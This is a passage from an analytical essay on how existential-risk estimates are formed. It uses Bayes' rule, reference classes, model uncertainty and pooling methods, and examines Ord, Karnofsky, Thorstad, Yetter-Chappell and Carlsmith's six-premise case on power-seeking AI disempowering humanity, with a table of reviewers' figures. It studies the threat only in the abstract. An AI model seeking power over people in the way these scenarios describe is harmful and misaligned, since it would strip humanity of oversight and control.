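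Reversing the order of the discussion can't change the probability for someone whose credences are consistent, because the chances of survival and catastrophe must add up to 100%, but it can make a large difference to someone who is still undecided. Suppose a reader finds good reasons to assign 60% to survival and 5% to catastrophe, and doesn't know how to assign the remaining 35%. The reader ends up with a 5% risk if survival is the default and a 40% risk if destruction is. That eightfold difference comes entirely from the order of the discussion, which is no reason to prefer either number. The premise that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity is also a strong claim that needs its own argument.

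In an exchange about climate change on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that, for existential risks, claiming that something won't cause a catastrophe requires more evidence than claiming that it plausibly could. The opponent, who had written a long report on climate risk, objected that the same reasoning would make antimicrobial resistance, mispriced water and bad monetary policy existential risks too, and that the total risk would then be so high that humanity could hardly have reached its present level of technology. The commenter replied that a tightly connected world economy is recent, so even if the chance of a cascading collapse were 5% per century, one would probably not have happened yet.

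The commenter was right that it takes less evidence to show that something is possible than to rule it out. But showing that something "could plausibly happen" supports only a weak conclusion, since it is compatible with a probability of one in a million. Someone who gives a figure such as 1 in 30 is making a much stronger claim. They reject a risk of one in a million as firmly as they reject near certainty, and they need an argument against each.

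Carlsmith faced a similar demand from a commenter who thought his 5% estimate much too low. Under the forum post announcing his draft report, the commenter objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. The commenter asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate above about 6% if present evidence could not, and how the world would look if the danger were real.

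Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if the reasons to expect less risk, such as the chance that smaller accidents will prompt people to act in time, came to seem weaker. He would also raise it if a community of experts as large and established as climate science agreed on a higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead gave one. But he did not think that the world looking consistent with doom was a reason to expect doom. He imagined a man called Bob who has been wrong in 99 of his 100 predictions. The world looks just as it would if Bob were about to be right, but it is still reasonable to doubt him.

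Carlsmith's answer is correct. An observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false is not evidence either way, so it should not change our credence in the claim. Carlsmith is one of the two authors whose figures critics call inflated, and he did not shift the burden of proof to optimists, even though doing so would have helped his case. Another participant added that a catastrophe and its absence should not be treated as equally likely by default, because most events as specific as an AI permanently disempowering humanity don't happen.

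### Ord's case against starting near zero

The dispute is therefore mainly about priors, and Ord defended his choice. In *The Precipice*, after giving his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI, he rejected the common sceptical practice of starting near zero and moving only on hard evidence. He thought it better to "start with a probability that reflects our overall impressions", then adjust it in light of the scientific evidence. He wrote that the two approaches converge when there is plenty of evidence, but that the starting point can matter when there isn't.

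For AI, he started from what he took to be experts' overall view that there is about a 1 in 2 chance of AI that outperforms humans at almost every task within the century. He added that if this happens, we shouldn't be shocked if such systems inherit our future. His 1 in 10 estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance that they would.

Bayes' rule shows how much the result depends on the prior, or starting, probability. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the strength of the evidence and is given in the table. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

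| Prior | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | about 111,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 1 |

Ord wrote that someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100 is not so far from his own estimate of 1 in 10, because it takes little evidence to move between the two figures. That is right for such a mild sceptic, who would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, but not for Thorstad, whose answer to Carlsmith's question is 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Moving him to Carlsmith's 5% would take a likelihood ratio of about 263,000.

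Ordinary evidence can have a ratio of that size. A newspaper report that a particular ticket won a draw among a million easily does, because papers seldom misprint the winning number, and a misprint would hardly ever produce that particular one. Abstract arguments rarely come close. For an argument to have a ratio of 111,000, arguments that good would have to turn up for fewer than one in 111,000 false claims of the same kind, and clever people argue persuasively for false conclusions far more often than that. A ratio of 111 is also demanding, though a careful report that had survived hostile review might reach it.

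Ord therefore has a point. Someone who starts at one in a million has more or less decided in advance that argument alone won't change the answer, and when a threat is new, argument may be all there is. Whether they are wrong to start there depends on whether one in a million is a reasonable prior for this kind of event.

His remark about convergence also needs a qualification. Shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds never changes. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10% and another at one in a million, and both then see evidence that cuts their odds by a factor of 1,000. They end at about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in a billion, which still differ by five orders of magnitude. The charge about the level of the estimates concerns gaps of this kind. Reassuring evidence would not close them, although overwhelming evidence that the danger was real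 would bring both people near 100%.

Relying on "overall impressions" also risks counting the same evidence twice, because a researcher who has spent years reading about a threat no longer has an impression unaffected by the arguments. Suppose a reader began at about 1 in 1,000, and arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of 111 raised the estimate to 10%. If the reader then took 10% as a starting point and counted the same arguments again, the estimate would rise to about 93%. Nothing indicates that Ord did this, but his method gives readers no way to check how much of the evidence the impression already includes.

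### Karnofsky on how much proof a forecast needs

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he denied that it was so extraordinary to expect AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future ("transformative AI") within a few decades.

He tried to put numbers on the common reaction that such forecasts are "too wild". One version starts from the number of centuries humans have existed, which is 500 to 50,000 depending on the definition. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior that this one is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

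Karnofsky put the probability that this century is decisive at 15–30%. He argued that if humanity has billions of years ahead, people alive now are among the very earliest, and early centuries are more likely to be decisive. If humanity will probably found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that any one of them is decisive is about 1 in 1,000. He conceded that this was still about a hundred times too low to support his estimate, and that a burden of proof remained. By Bayes' rule, meeting it takes evidence about 180 to 430 times more likely if this century is decisive than if it is not. He pointed to further signs that this century is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

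A different calculation gave him a much higher prior. An Open Philanthropy report estimated when AI with general human-level abilities would arrive, using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and their lack of success so far. Since serious work began only in 1956 and investment was growing fast, the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. The report's best guesses were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own figure for 2100 was about two-thirds. Reaching it from a prior of 20% requires a likelihood ratio of only 8.

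In a summary published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he described such calculations as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof here". He largely succeeded on the arrival of AI, and rapid progress since 2021 has strengthened his case. But Ord's 1 in 10 combines the chance that highly capable AI arrives this century with the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The calculation supports only the first, because a prior for when a technology will arrive is very little evidence of whether it will kill or disempower humanity. A critic can grant a 1 in 2 chance of arrival and still put the chance of catastrophe after that at 1 in 50,000, for a total of 1 in 100,000.

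Karnofsky also distrusted sceptical rules that are too general. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, he wrote, and a way of reasoning that would reliably make them deny it is "dangerous". He is right that a general rule shouldn't override specific evidence that a century is unusual, but his complaint is weak as an argument about probability. If there are 100,000 centuries, and people in every one of them deny that theirs is the most important, people in 99,999 of them are right. The rule is dangerous because of the harm the single mistake could do, a concern that belongs with Price's point about unequal consequences.

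### Thorstad's low default

In *Epistemics (Part 6)*, Thorstad (2023) listed several claims by effective altruists that most observers regard as extraordinary, including that existential risk is now very high. He argued that such claims need extraordinary evidence, and that showing they are physically possible or that a few considerations favour them is not enough.

This principle is just Bayes' rule with a low prior, and Karnofsky accepts it too. Applying it requires showing that a given claim is extraordinary, and the post could do more to show this. Its two examples are the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that some UFO sightings are genuine and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan. Thorstad may be right about both, but they give no information about the prior for an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI. The opinion of most observers may be evidence, but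 it is not a prior either.

Other writers have tried to define the term. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) treats reincarnation as extraordinary because accepting it would overturn much of what science has established. *Extraordinary claims*, on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, gives two marks of an extraordinary claim: a breach of deep regularities in how the world works, and complex or precise detail that nothing yet supports. It doesn't count how important the consequences are or how many people believe the claim. On this account, the claim that a virus will kill everyone isn't extraordinary just because the outcome is extreme, since such a virus would break no known law of nature. A long, exact story about how an AI system will seize power might be extraordinary because of its detail.

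Thorstad's later argument also concerns detail, and it is stronger. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he observed that people can invent countless claims about the long-term future, many of which exclude one another. He imagined a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and said he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since rival claims can't all be true, most must have very low probabilities. A strong claim about the future should therefore get a negligible probability by default, and anyone who wants to assign a higher one must argue for it.

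The mathematics is sound. If 1,000 claims exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. But this doesn't identify which claims deserve the low numbers. The number of competing claims also depends on how finely someone divides up the future. Someone could divide it into just two, "humanity suffers an existential catastrophe this century" and "it does not". The first claim covers every detailed story that ends in catastrophe, so it can be fairly likely even if each story is very unlikely.

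The argument therefore works much better against some of Thorstad's targets than others. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form he attacks, puts the risk at 10–20% this century and predicts that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. There are many alternatives to such a detailed prediction. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 concerns one broad event in one century, and the alternatives to it are other levels of risk. One in a million is one of these alternatives, and it isn't a better default merely because it is small.

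Yetter-Chappell, whose appeal to a small chance of high stakes had prompted the post, replied in the comments that he did not find carol scenarios remotely as credible as the time of perils. He wrote that anyone who disagreed would have to argue about that directly. Thorstad had also said that there is no way to avoid arguing about which claims are more plausible, though he and Yetter-Chappell have different priors.

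### The choice of reference class

People usually defend a prior by pointing to a reference class, a set of past cases that they take to resemble the new one. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn that record into a prior. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives it a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next trial. The counts below are rough and only illustrate how much the prior can vary across three defensible reference classes.

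| Reference class | Record | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries since modern humans appeared | No extinctions in 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 | 333 in favour of the risk |
| Major new technologies | No extinctions in 100 | 1 in 102 | 11 in favour of the risk |
| Other human species that met *Homo sapiens* | 5 of 5 died out | 43% | 7 against the risk |

The rule gives 6 in 7 for the last row. Halving that, to allow for Ord's 1 in 2 chance that AI surpasses humans this century, leaves 43%. The highest prior is nearly 1,300 times the lowest, and none of the priors is based on facts about AI systems or laboratories.

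Humanity has survived for 3,000 centuries, which is good evidence that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is low, and Ord relied on this record for his low estimates of natural risks. For almost all of that time, however, no one could engineer a virus or build a computer. A critic who applies the same record to AI assumes that the new technology makes little difference, which is the point in dispute.

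The record of new technologies is more relevant, but its hundred cases include the printing press as well as nuclear weapons, and none of them was more capable than its makers. Someone who counted only the technologies that could conceivably have destroyed civilisation might have three cases left, and the rule would then give a probability of 1 in 5.

The comparison with displaced species relies on the most assumptions. It requires AI systems to have their own goals and compete with people for the same resources, and Carlsmith needed several of his premises to argue for something similar. Researchers also dispute how much our ancestors contributed to the disappearance of the other human species. Gorillas and chimpanzees still exist, but it would also count as an existential catastrophe if humanity ended up at the mercy of another species, as they are.

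A researcher who can't choose among the reference classes may spread credence over all of them, which leads to the separate reply about model uncertainty. Neither side has yet justified its default. Ord gave a good reason not to start automatically at one in a million for human-made threats, but rejecting that prior does not establish one near 10%, and his impressions of AI need the same defence as any other reference class. Thorstad justified a low default for elaborate predictions about the next million years, but he has not shown that it also applies to the simpler claim that this century is dangerous.

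The appeal to a burden of proof therefore directly answers the charge that the estimates are too high only when it defends a particular prior, as Ord and Karnofsky tried to do. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the estimates lack evidence, because optimists' failure to prove humanity safe is not an argument for the 1 in 30 figure.

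## The reply that uncertainty about models keeps the risk from being tiny

A researcher who gives equal credence to each of those three reference classes gets a prior of about 15%, nearly all of which comes from the extinction of the other human species. The 3,000 centuries of human survival barely affect the result, because the largest of the three estimates dominates the average.

In *X-risk agnosticism*, Yetter-Chappell used this feature of averages to make a general reply to sceptics. He argued that there are several reasonable ways to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe this century. One is to extrapolate from human history, in which nothing has yet wiped us out. Another starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. This may mean that something usually destroys intelligent species before they spread. People can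 also defer to specialists on each danger, or weigh the arguments themselves. Some of these approaches give disturbingly high figures, and he didn't think he could confidently rule them out. They therefore deserve some weight, so the overall credence can't be tiny.

This argument relies on model uncertainty, which is doubt about which method of estimating a risk is right, rather than doubt within a single method. Yetter-Chappell thought estimates from about 0.1% to 5% were reasonable and leaned towards 1%. He admitted these were "basically made-up numbers" that he could not robustly defend. He said he was no expert, had not yet read *The Precipice*, and would not object if better-informed people held a more extreme view in either direction. He guessed that the risk per century is most likely so low that no catastrophe ever happens, and his 1% comes from the possibility that this guess is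 wrong.

He was much more confident that no single objection could rule out the risk. He could imagine an argument that moved him from 1% to 0.1%, but not one that discredited every gloomy approach at once. This is an advantage over a case that rests on one chain of reasoning, because a critic who shows that the comparison with other human species is useless would still have to answer the argument from the Fermi paradox.

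### How much weight is enough?

If each approach *i* has a weight *wᵢ* and gives an estimate *pᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1, the overall probability is

P = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Suppose one approach puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 5%. If the first gets 90% of the weight and the second gets 10%, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5%. Almost all of that comes from the second approach. If the second approach's weight falls to 0.1%, the result falls to about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The last column of the table shows the result of averaging the logarithms of the two estimates instead.

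| Weight on the 5% estimate | Ordinary average | Average of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25,000 in a million | 224 in a million |
| 10% | 5,000 in a million | 3 in a million |
| 1% | 500 in a million | 1.1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 51 in a million | 1.0 in a million |

"I can't confidently exclude it" fits several of these rows. Someone who is 99% sure that an approach is worthless might say it, and so might someone who is 60% sure, but the second person's ordinary average would be 40 times the first's. The average also depends on which approaches are listed. If one of four equally weighted approaches gives 5% and the others give practically zero, the average is 1.25%. Adding four more approaches that give practically zero lowers it to about 0.6%, although nobody has learned anything about the danger.

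The formula makes very low figures harder to defend. A weight of 1% on Carlsmith's original 5% would raise Thorstad's 0.00002% to 0.05%, 2,500 times higher, and even a weight of 1 in 250,000 would double Thorstad's figure. If Thorstad answered that his figure already includes his doubts about his own reasoning, he would be claiming to be extraordinarily sure that Carlsmith's way of estimating the risk is wrong, and that confidence would need an argument as much as Carlsmith's 5% does.

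### Averaging probabilities or logarithms

With the 90% and 10% weights, averaging logarithms gives about 3 in a million, roughly 1,700 times less than the ordinary average. The choice of method therefore matters more here than cutting the weight on the pessimistic estimate by a factor of 100, but it makes little difference when the estimates are moderate. For example, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combined reports of 30% and 80% with equal weights and got 55% by ordinary averaging and 57% by the logarithmic method.

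Tammet and colleagues worked out when each rule gives the correct probability. Ordinary averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each is weighted by its probability of applying. Averaging logarithms is correct in some other cases, such as when both sources exaggerate the strength of their evidence to the same degree. If the sources have independent evidence and started from the same prior, neither average is correct. Instead, the odds should be multiplied, with a correction so that the prior counts only once.

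Yetter-Chappell's argument depends on the first of these situations. It fits a researcher who thinks that either Carlsmith's model of AI or a rival model is true and doesn't know which. It fits his own list less well, because humanity's record of survival and the opinions of specialists can both be evidence about the same risk, rather than alternatives. Suppose two people start at 1% and each finds independent evidence that lowers the estimate to 0.1%. Someone who has all the evidence should be at about 0.01%. If each had found evidence that raised the estimate to 5%, the combined figure would be about 22%. So a set of approaches that all give at least 0.1% guarantees an overall risk of at least 0.1% only if they are rival models.

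*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that using logarithms to average forecasts typically works better than ordinary averaging on real-world data, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts' low probabilities. A forecaster who says one in a million may know something that rules the event out, and an ordinary average mostly discards that information. But there are no real-world data for comparing the two methods on existential catastrophes.

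The logarithmic method has the opposite weakness, since a single overconfident person can pull the result almost to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If another expert said 5%, averaging the logarithms of the two estimates with equal weight would give about 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is far too low when a competent physicist has said 5%. The weight a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ deserves depends on whether it allows for the chance that its author has made a mistake.

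### The chance that a calculation is wrong

Toby Ord had worked on this question twelve years before he published his table. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

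The overall probability of a catastrophe is a weighted average of a report's estimate and the probability we should assign if the report is wrong. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

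Flaws in scientific work are common enough to make this a serious concern. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones. About 11% of sampled statistical results in two leading journals contained errors. Ord and colleagues distinguished calculation mistakes from failures of the model and of the underlying theory. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test was a model failure. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because no one yet knew that radioactive decay generates heat.

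A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. Quoting 2 in a billion as the whole risk ignores the much larger uncertainty about whether the analysis is correct.

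"Probing the Improbable" considers the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it. It replies that when a calculated probability is extremely low, practically any alternative is higher. It also acknowledges that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate. Doubt has a smaller effect on figures like Ord's later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that the reasoning behind his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is unsound, and that the risk would then be one in a million. The overall probability is about 1 in 60, half his original figure. A critic who started at one in a million and gave the two figures the same even weights would also arrive at about 1 in 60, which is more than 16,000 times the critic's original figure.

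### A failed safety argument is not evidence of danger

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument for safety is wrong. In the example above, the authors simply assumed that it was 1 in 1,000. If it is one in a million, the overall probability is 2 in a billion, only twice the report's figure. The chance of a mistake limits how much risk the report could have missed, but it doesn't determine how much risk there is.

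The safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had just the kind of flaw that *Probing the Improbable* warns about. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had overlooked a selection effect, namely that people can observe only a universe in which their own planet has survived. But when they corrected the analysis, they concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, a bound 2,000 times lower than the old one.

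Ord and colleagues agreed that P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate and that we have very little idea what it should be for the LHC, but they thought it overly bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They derived that threshold by assuming that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. This is a reasonable demand to make of the people who run a collider, but as a claim about probability it repeats the burden-of-proof reply. If the safety case fails, readers return to the credence they held before they read it, and a high credence at that point would still have to be justified.

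The paper makes a similar point in reply to an objection. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the paper's argument might seem to forbid dropping pencils. The reply is that there is no plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil could do this, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. Whether a plausible mechanism exists therefore matters a great deal, and researchers can describe how engineered pandemics or hostile AI might kill people on a huge scale. That is a reason to reject an extremely low P(X | not A), but it comes from the facts about viruses and AI systems, and the bare possibility of error adds nothing to it.

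The paper also doesn't apply well to most of Thorstad's criticism, because it warns against trusting a calculation that produces a tiny probability, while Thorstad usually relies on a low prior. A defender can still doubt that prior but has to argue against it directly, as Ord and Karnofsky did.

More work can shrink the uncertainty. The main safety analysis of black holes at the LHC relied on three separate arguments: that such black holes would quickly decay, that any remaining ones would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The black holes could be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Someone who wants to justify a very low estimate of the risk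 from AI or pandemics could try to build a similar case, though arguments about the same technology are seldom fully independent.

### Rendall on the risk over centuries and millennia

Matthew Rendall applied model uncertainty to Thorstad's work in two forum posts in April 2024, *Space settlement and the time of perils* and *Extinction risk and longtermism*. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which allowed for a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. At that constant rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall found the figure for a century plausible but thought the one for 10,000 years was much too low.

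Rendall argued that a constant rate makes sense only for people who are sure the rate is fixed. Asteroids and nuclear war threaten us for as long as we are exposed to them, but superintelligent AI may be a danger we pass through once. It may also be impossible to build, in which case it never posed a risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's rate was at least ten times too high.

Averaging Stern's rate with one ten times lower has opposite effects over different periods:

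| Annual extinction risk | Extinction within 100 years | Survival for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% (following Ng) | 1.0% | 37% |
| Equal credence in both | 5.3% | 18% |

Over a century, the higher rate dominates and the risk stays substantial, but over 10,000 years the lower rate dominates and survival becomes thousands of times more likely than Stern's rate implies. Rendall wanted the second result because it supports caring about the distant future even if the present is dangerous. That result offers little support for Ord's table, which covers a single century, and Rendall gave no evidence for Stern's rate beyond finding it plausible.

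Some of Rendall's claims help the critics. Rendall held that a nuclear war might kill most people but probably wouldn't kill everyone, and that some suspected existential risks may not exist. The claim about nuclear war lowers estimates of extinction more than estimates of existential catastrophe, which is a wider category. But anyone who accepts both claims should expect some published figures to fall.

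### Where do the weights come from?

Rendall also suggested a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A commenter asked "Why not 0.5%? Why not 50%?" Rendall answered that the figure was a subjective judgement. The same question applies to the weights in Yetter-Chappell's average. Anyone who can't justify a 1% risk directly can reach that figure by giving a 20% weight to a model in which the risk is 5%, but then has to justify the 20%.

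Yetter-Chappell largely accepts this. His *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), which extends the argument of *Probing the Improbable* to the value of the future, allows that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it warranted. He does so himself with "Pascalian muggers", imaginary strangers who promise astronomical rewards for a small sum, but he finds dangers to humanity far more credible. Replying to *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he added that a critic who treats his own priors as justified by default, and everyone else's as unjustified until "supported by extensive argument", is "stacking the deck". His position is fair to both sides, but it leaves how much weight each claim deserves as a matter of opinion.

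Thorstad made another objection on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, in a passage that a commenter quoted under Mathers's question. Almost every time he presents a paper, someone asks whether he isn't uncertain about the point at issue. He said this reply "works in isolation, but can't just keep being repeated", since each use lowers the defender's estimate by some orders of magnitude. He was talking about the value of the future, but the objection also applies to the level of risk. If a catastrophe requires three independent claims to be true, and a defender gives each a 1% credence only because it can't be ruled out, the probability of all three is one in a million. To get a higher probability, the defender needs positive reasons to think some of the claims likely, such as those Carlsmith tried to give for his premises.

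Even with Yetter-Chappell's own numbers, the reply doesn't justify an estimate as high as Ord's 1 in 6. Yetter-Chappell's 1% is about 17 times lower, and the bottom of his range is 167 times lower. He described anything above 5% as feeling more extreme, and both Ord's total and Ord's 1 in 10 for AI alone are above that. Averaging estimates of 5% or less can't produce 1 in 6. Including the 43% estimate from the comparison with other human species could, but it would need a weight of nearly 40% if the other approaches give estimates close to zero.

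This is a direct and quite good reply to a critic who says the estimates are too high and puts the risk at one in a million, because that critic must be almost certain that every more pessimistic model is wrong. It does not answer a critic who thinks Ord's total is ten or a hundred times too high, since Yetter-Chappell's range includes risks that low. It also does not answer the charge that the estimates lack evidence, because the weights given to the models have just as little evidence behind them.

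The average also carries over any error in the highest estimate. If the approach that gave 5% should have given 0.05%, the average with a 10% weight on that approach falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. The average would barely change if the low estimate should have been one in 100 million instead of one in a million. A defender who relies on the average therefore has to show that the methods that give the highest estimates don't exaggerate, which is what critics of those methods dispute.

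## Whether the methods of estimation push figures up or down

Critics and defenders both think the usual methods are systematically biased, but in opposite directions. Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought its 5% estimate was much too low and suspected that multiplying the probabilities of many steps had lowered it. titotal argues that ranking many threats inflates the estimate for whichever one comes out on top. Both arguments could be right, because Carlsmith multiplied steps for a single threat, while Ord estimated and compared many threats.

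### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can predict what gaining power over people would achieve. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* sets out six premises about what happens by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. As a reviewer, Thorstad gave his own numbers.

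| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 75% | 0.87 |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
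| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% | about 230,000 |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that such systems will arrive, and slightly more confident that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. Their estimates differ by a factor of 400 on alignment difficulty and 80 on disempowerment, which together make a factor of 32,000. The other four premises add a factor of only about 7. Almost the whole dispute is therefore about whether it will be hard to build AI that doesn't seek power, and whether people could regain control of AI that does.

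Carlsmith (2021) published the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with a summary of everyone's estimates, and later added two more reviews. The table lists the estimates as percentages, ordered from the lowest overall estimate to the highest. Each reviewer gave their own overall estimate and did not have to calculate it by multiplying their other estimates.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Overall |
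|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
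| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |

The median estimate is about 3%, a little below Carlsmith's 5%. Thorstad's estimate is 20,000 times lower than the next lowest from a named reviewer, and the anonymous computer scientist may have misread the last premise. The other ten estimates range from 0.4% to 77%, a factor of nearly 200.

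### The multi-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, his chance of passing the last two would have been 25%, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

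Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example to warn against the multi-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. The Arbital entry *multiple stage fallacy* traces it to three mistakes. People don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a stage. They also prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

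The mistake about earlier stages is the least obvious. Suppose a researcher gives equal credence to two pictures of AI, one in which each of six steps has a 90% chance and one in which each has a 30% chance. Each step taken alone then looks 60% likely, and multiplying the six together gives 4.7%, but the correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 27%. Each step that comes true is evidence for the first picture, so the researcher should give 60% to the first step, 75% to the second if the first has happened, and about 90% to the last if all the others have. It is hard to revise an estimate that much when one has only imagined the earlier steps coming true.

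The reviewers' answers fit this pattern. Among the five who put alignment difficulty at 70% or more, the median estimate for disempowerment was 90%, compared with 30% among the five who put alignment difficulty at 50% or less. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the reviewers' general views about AI influenced their answers on several premises at once.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, made the objection most fully. If someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the combined probability tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's numbers were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

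Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. His report's appendix has a version with only three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. If using more steps had lowered his estimate, halving the number of steps should have raised it. But this is a weak test, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

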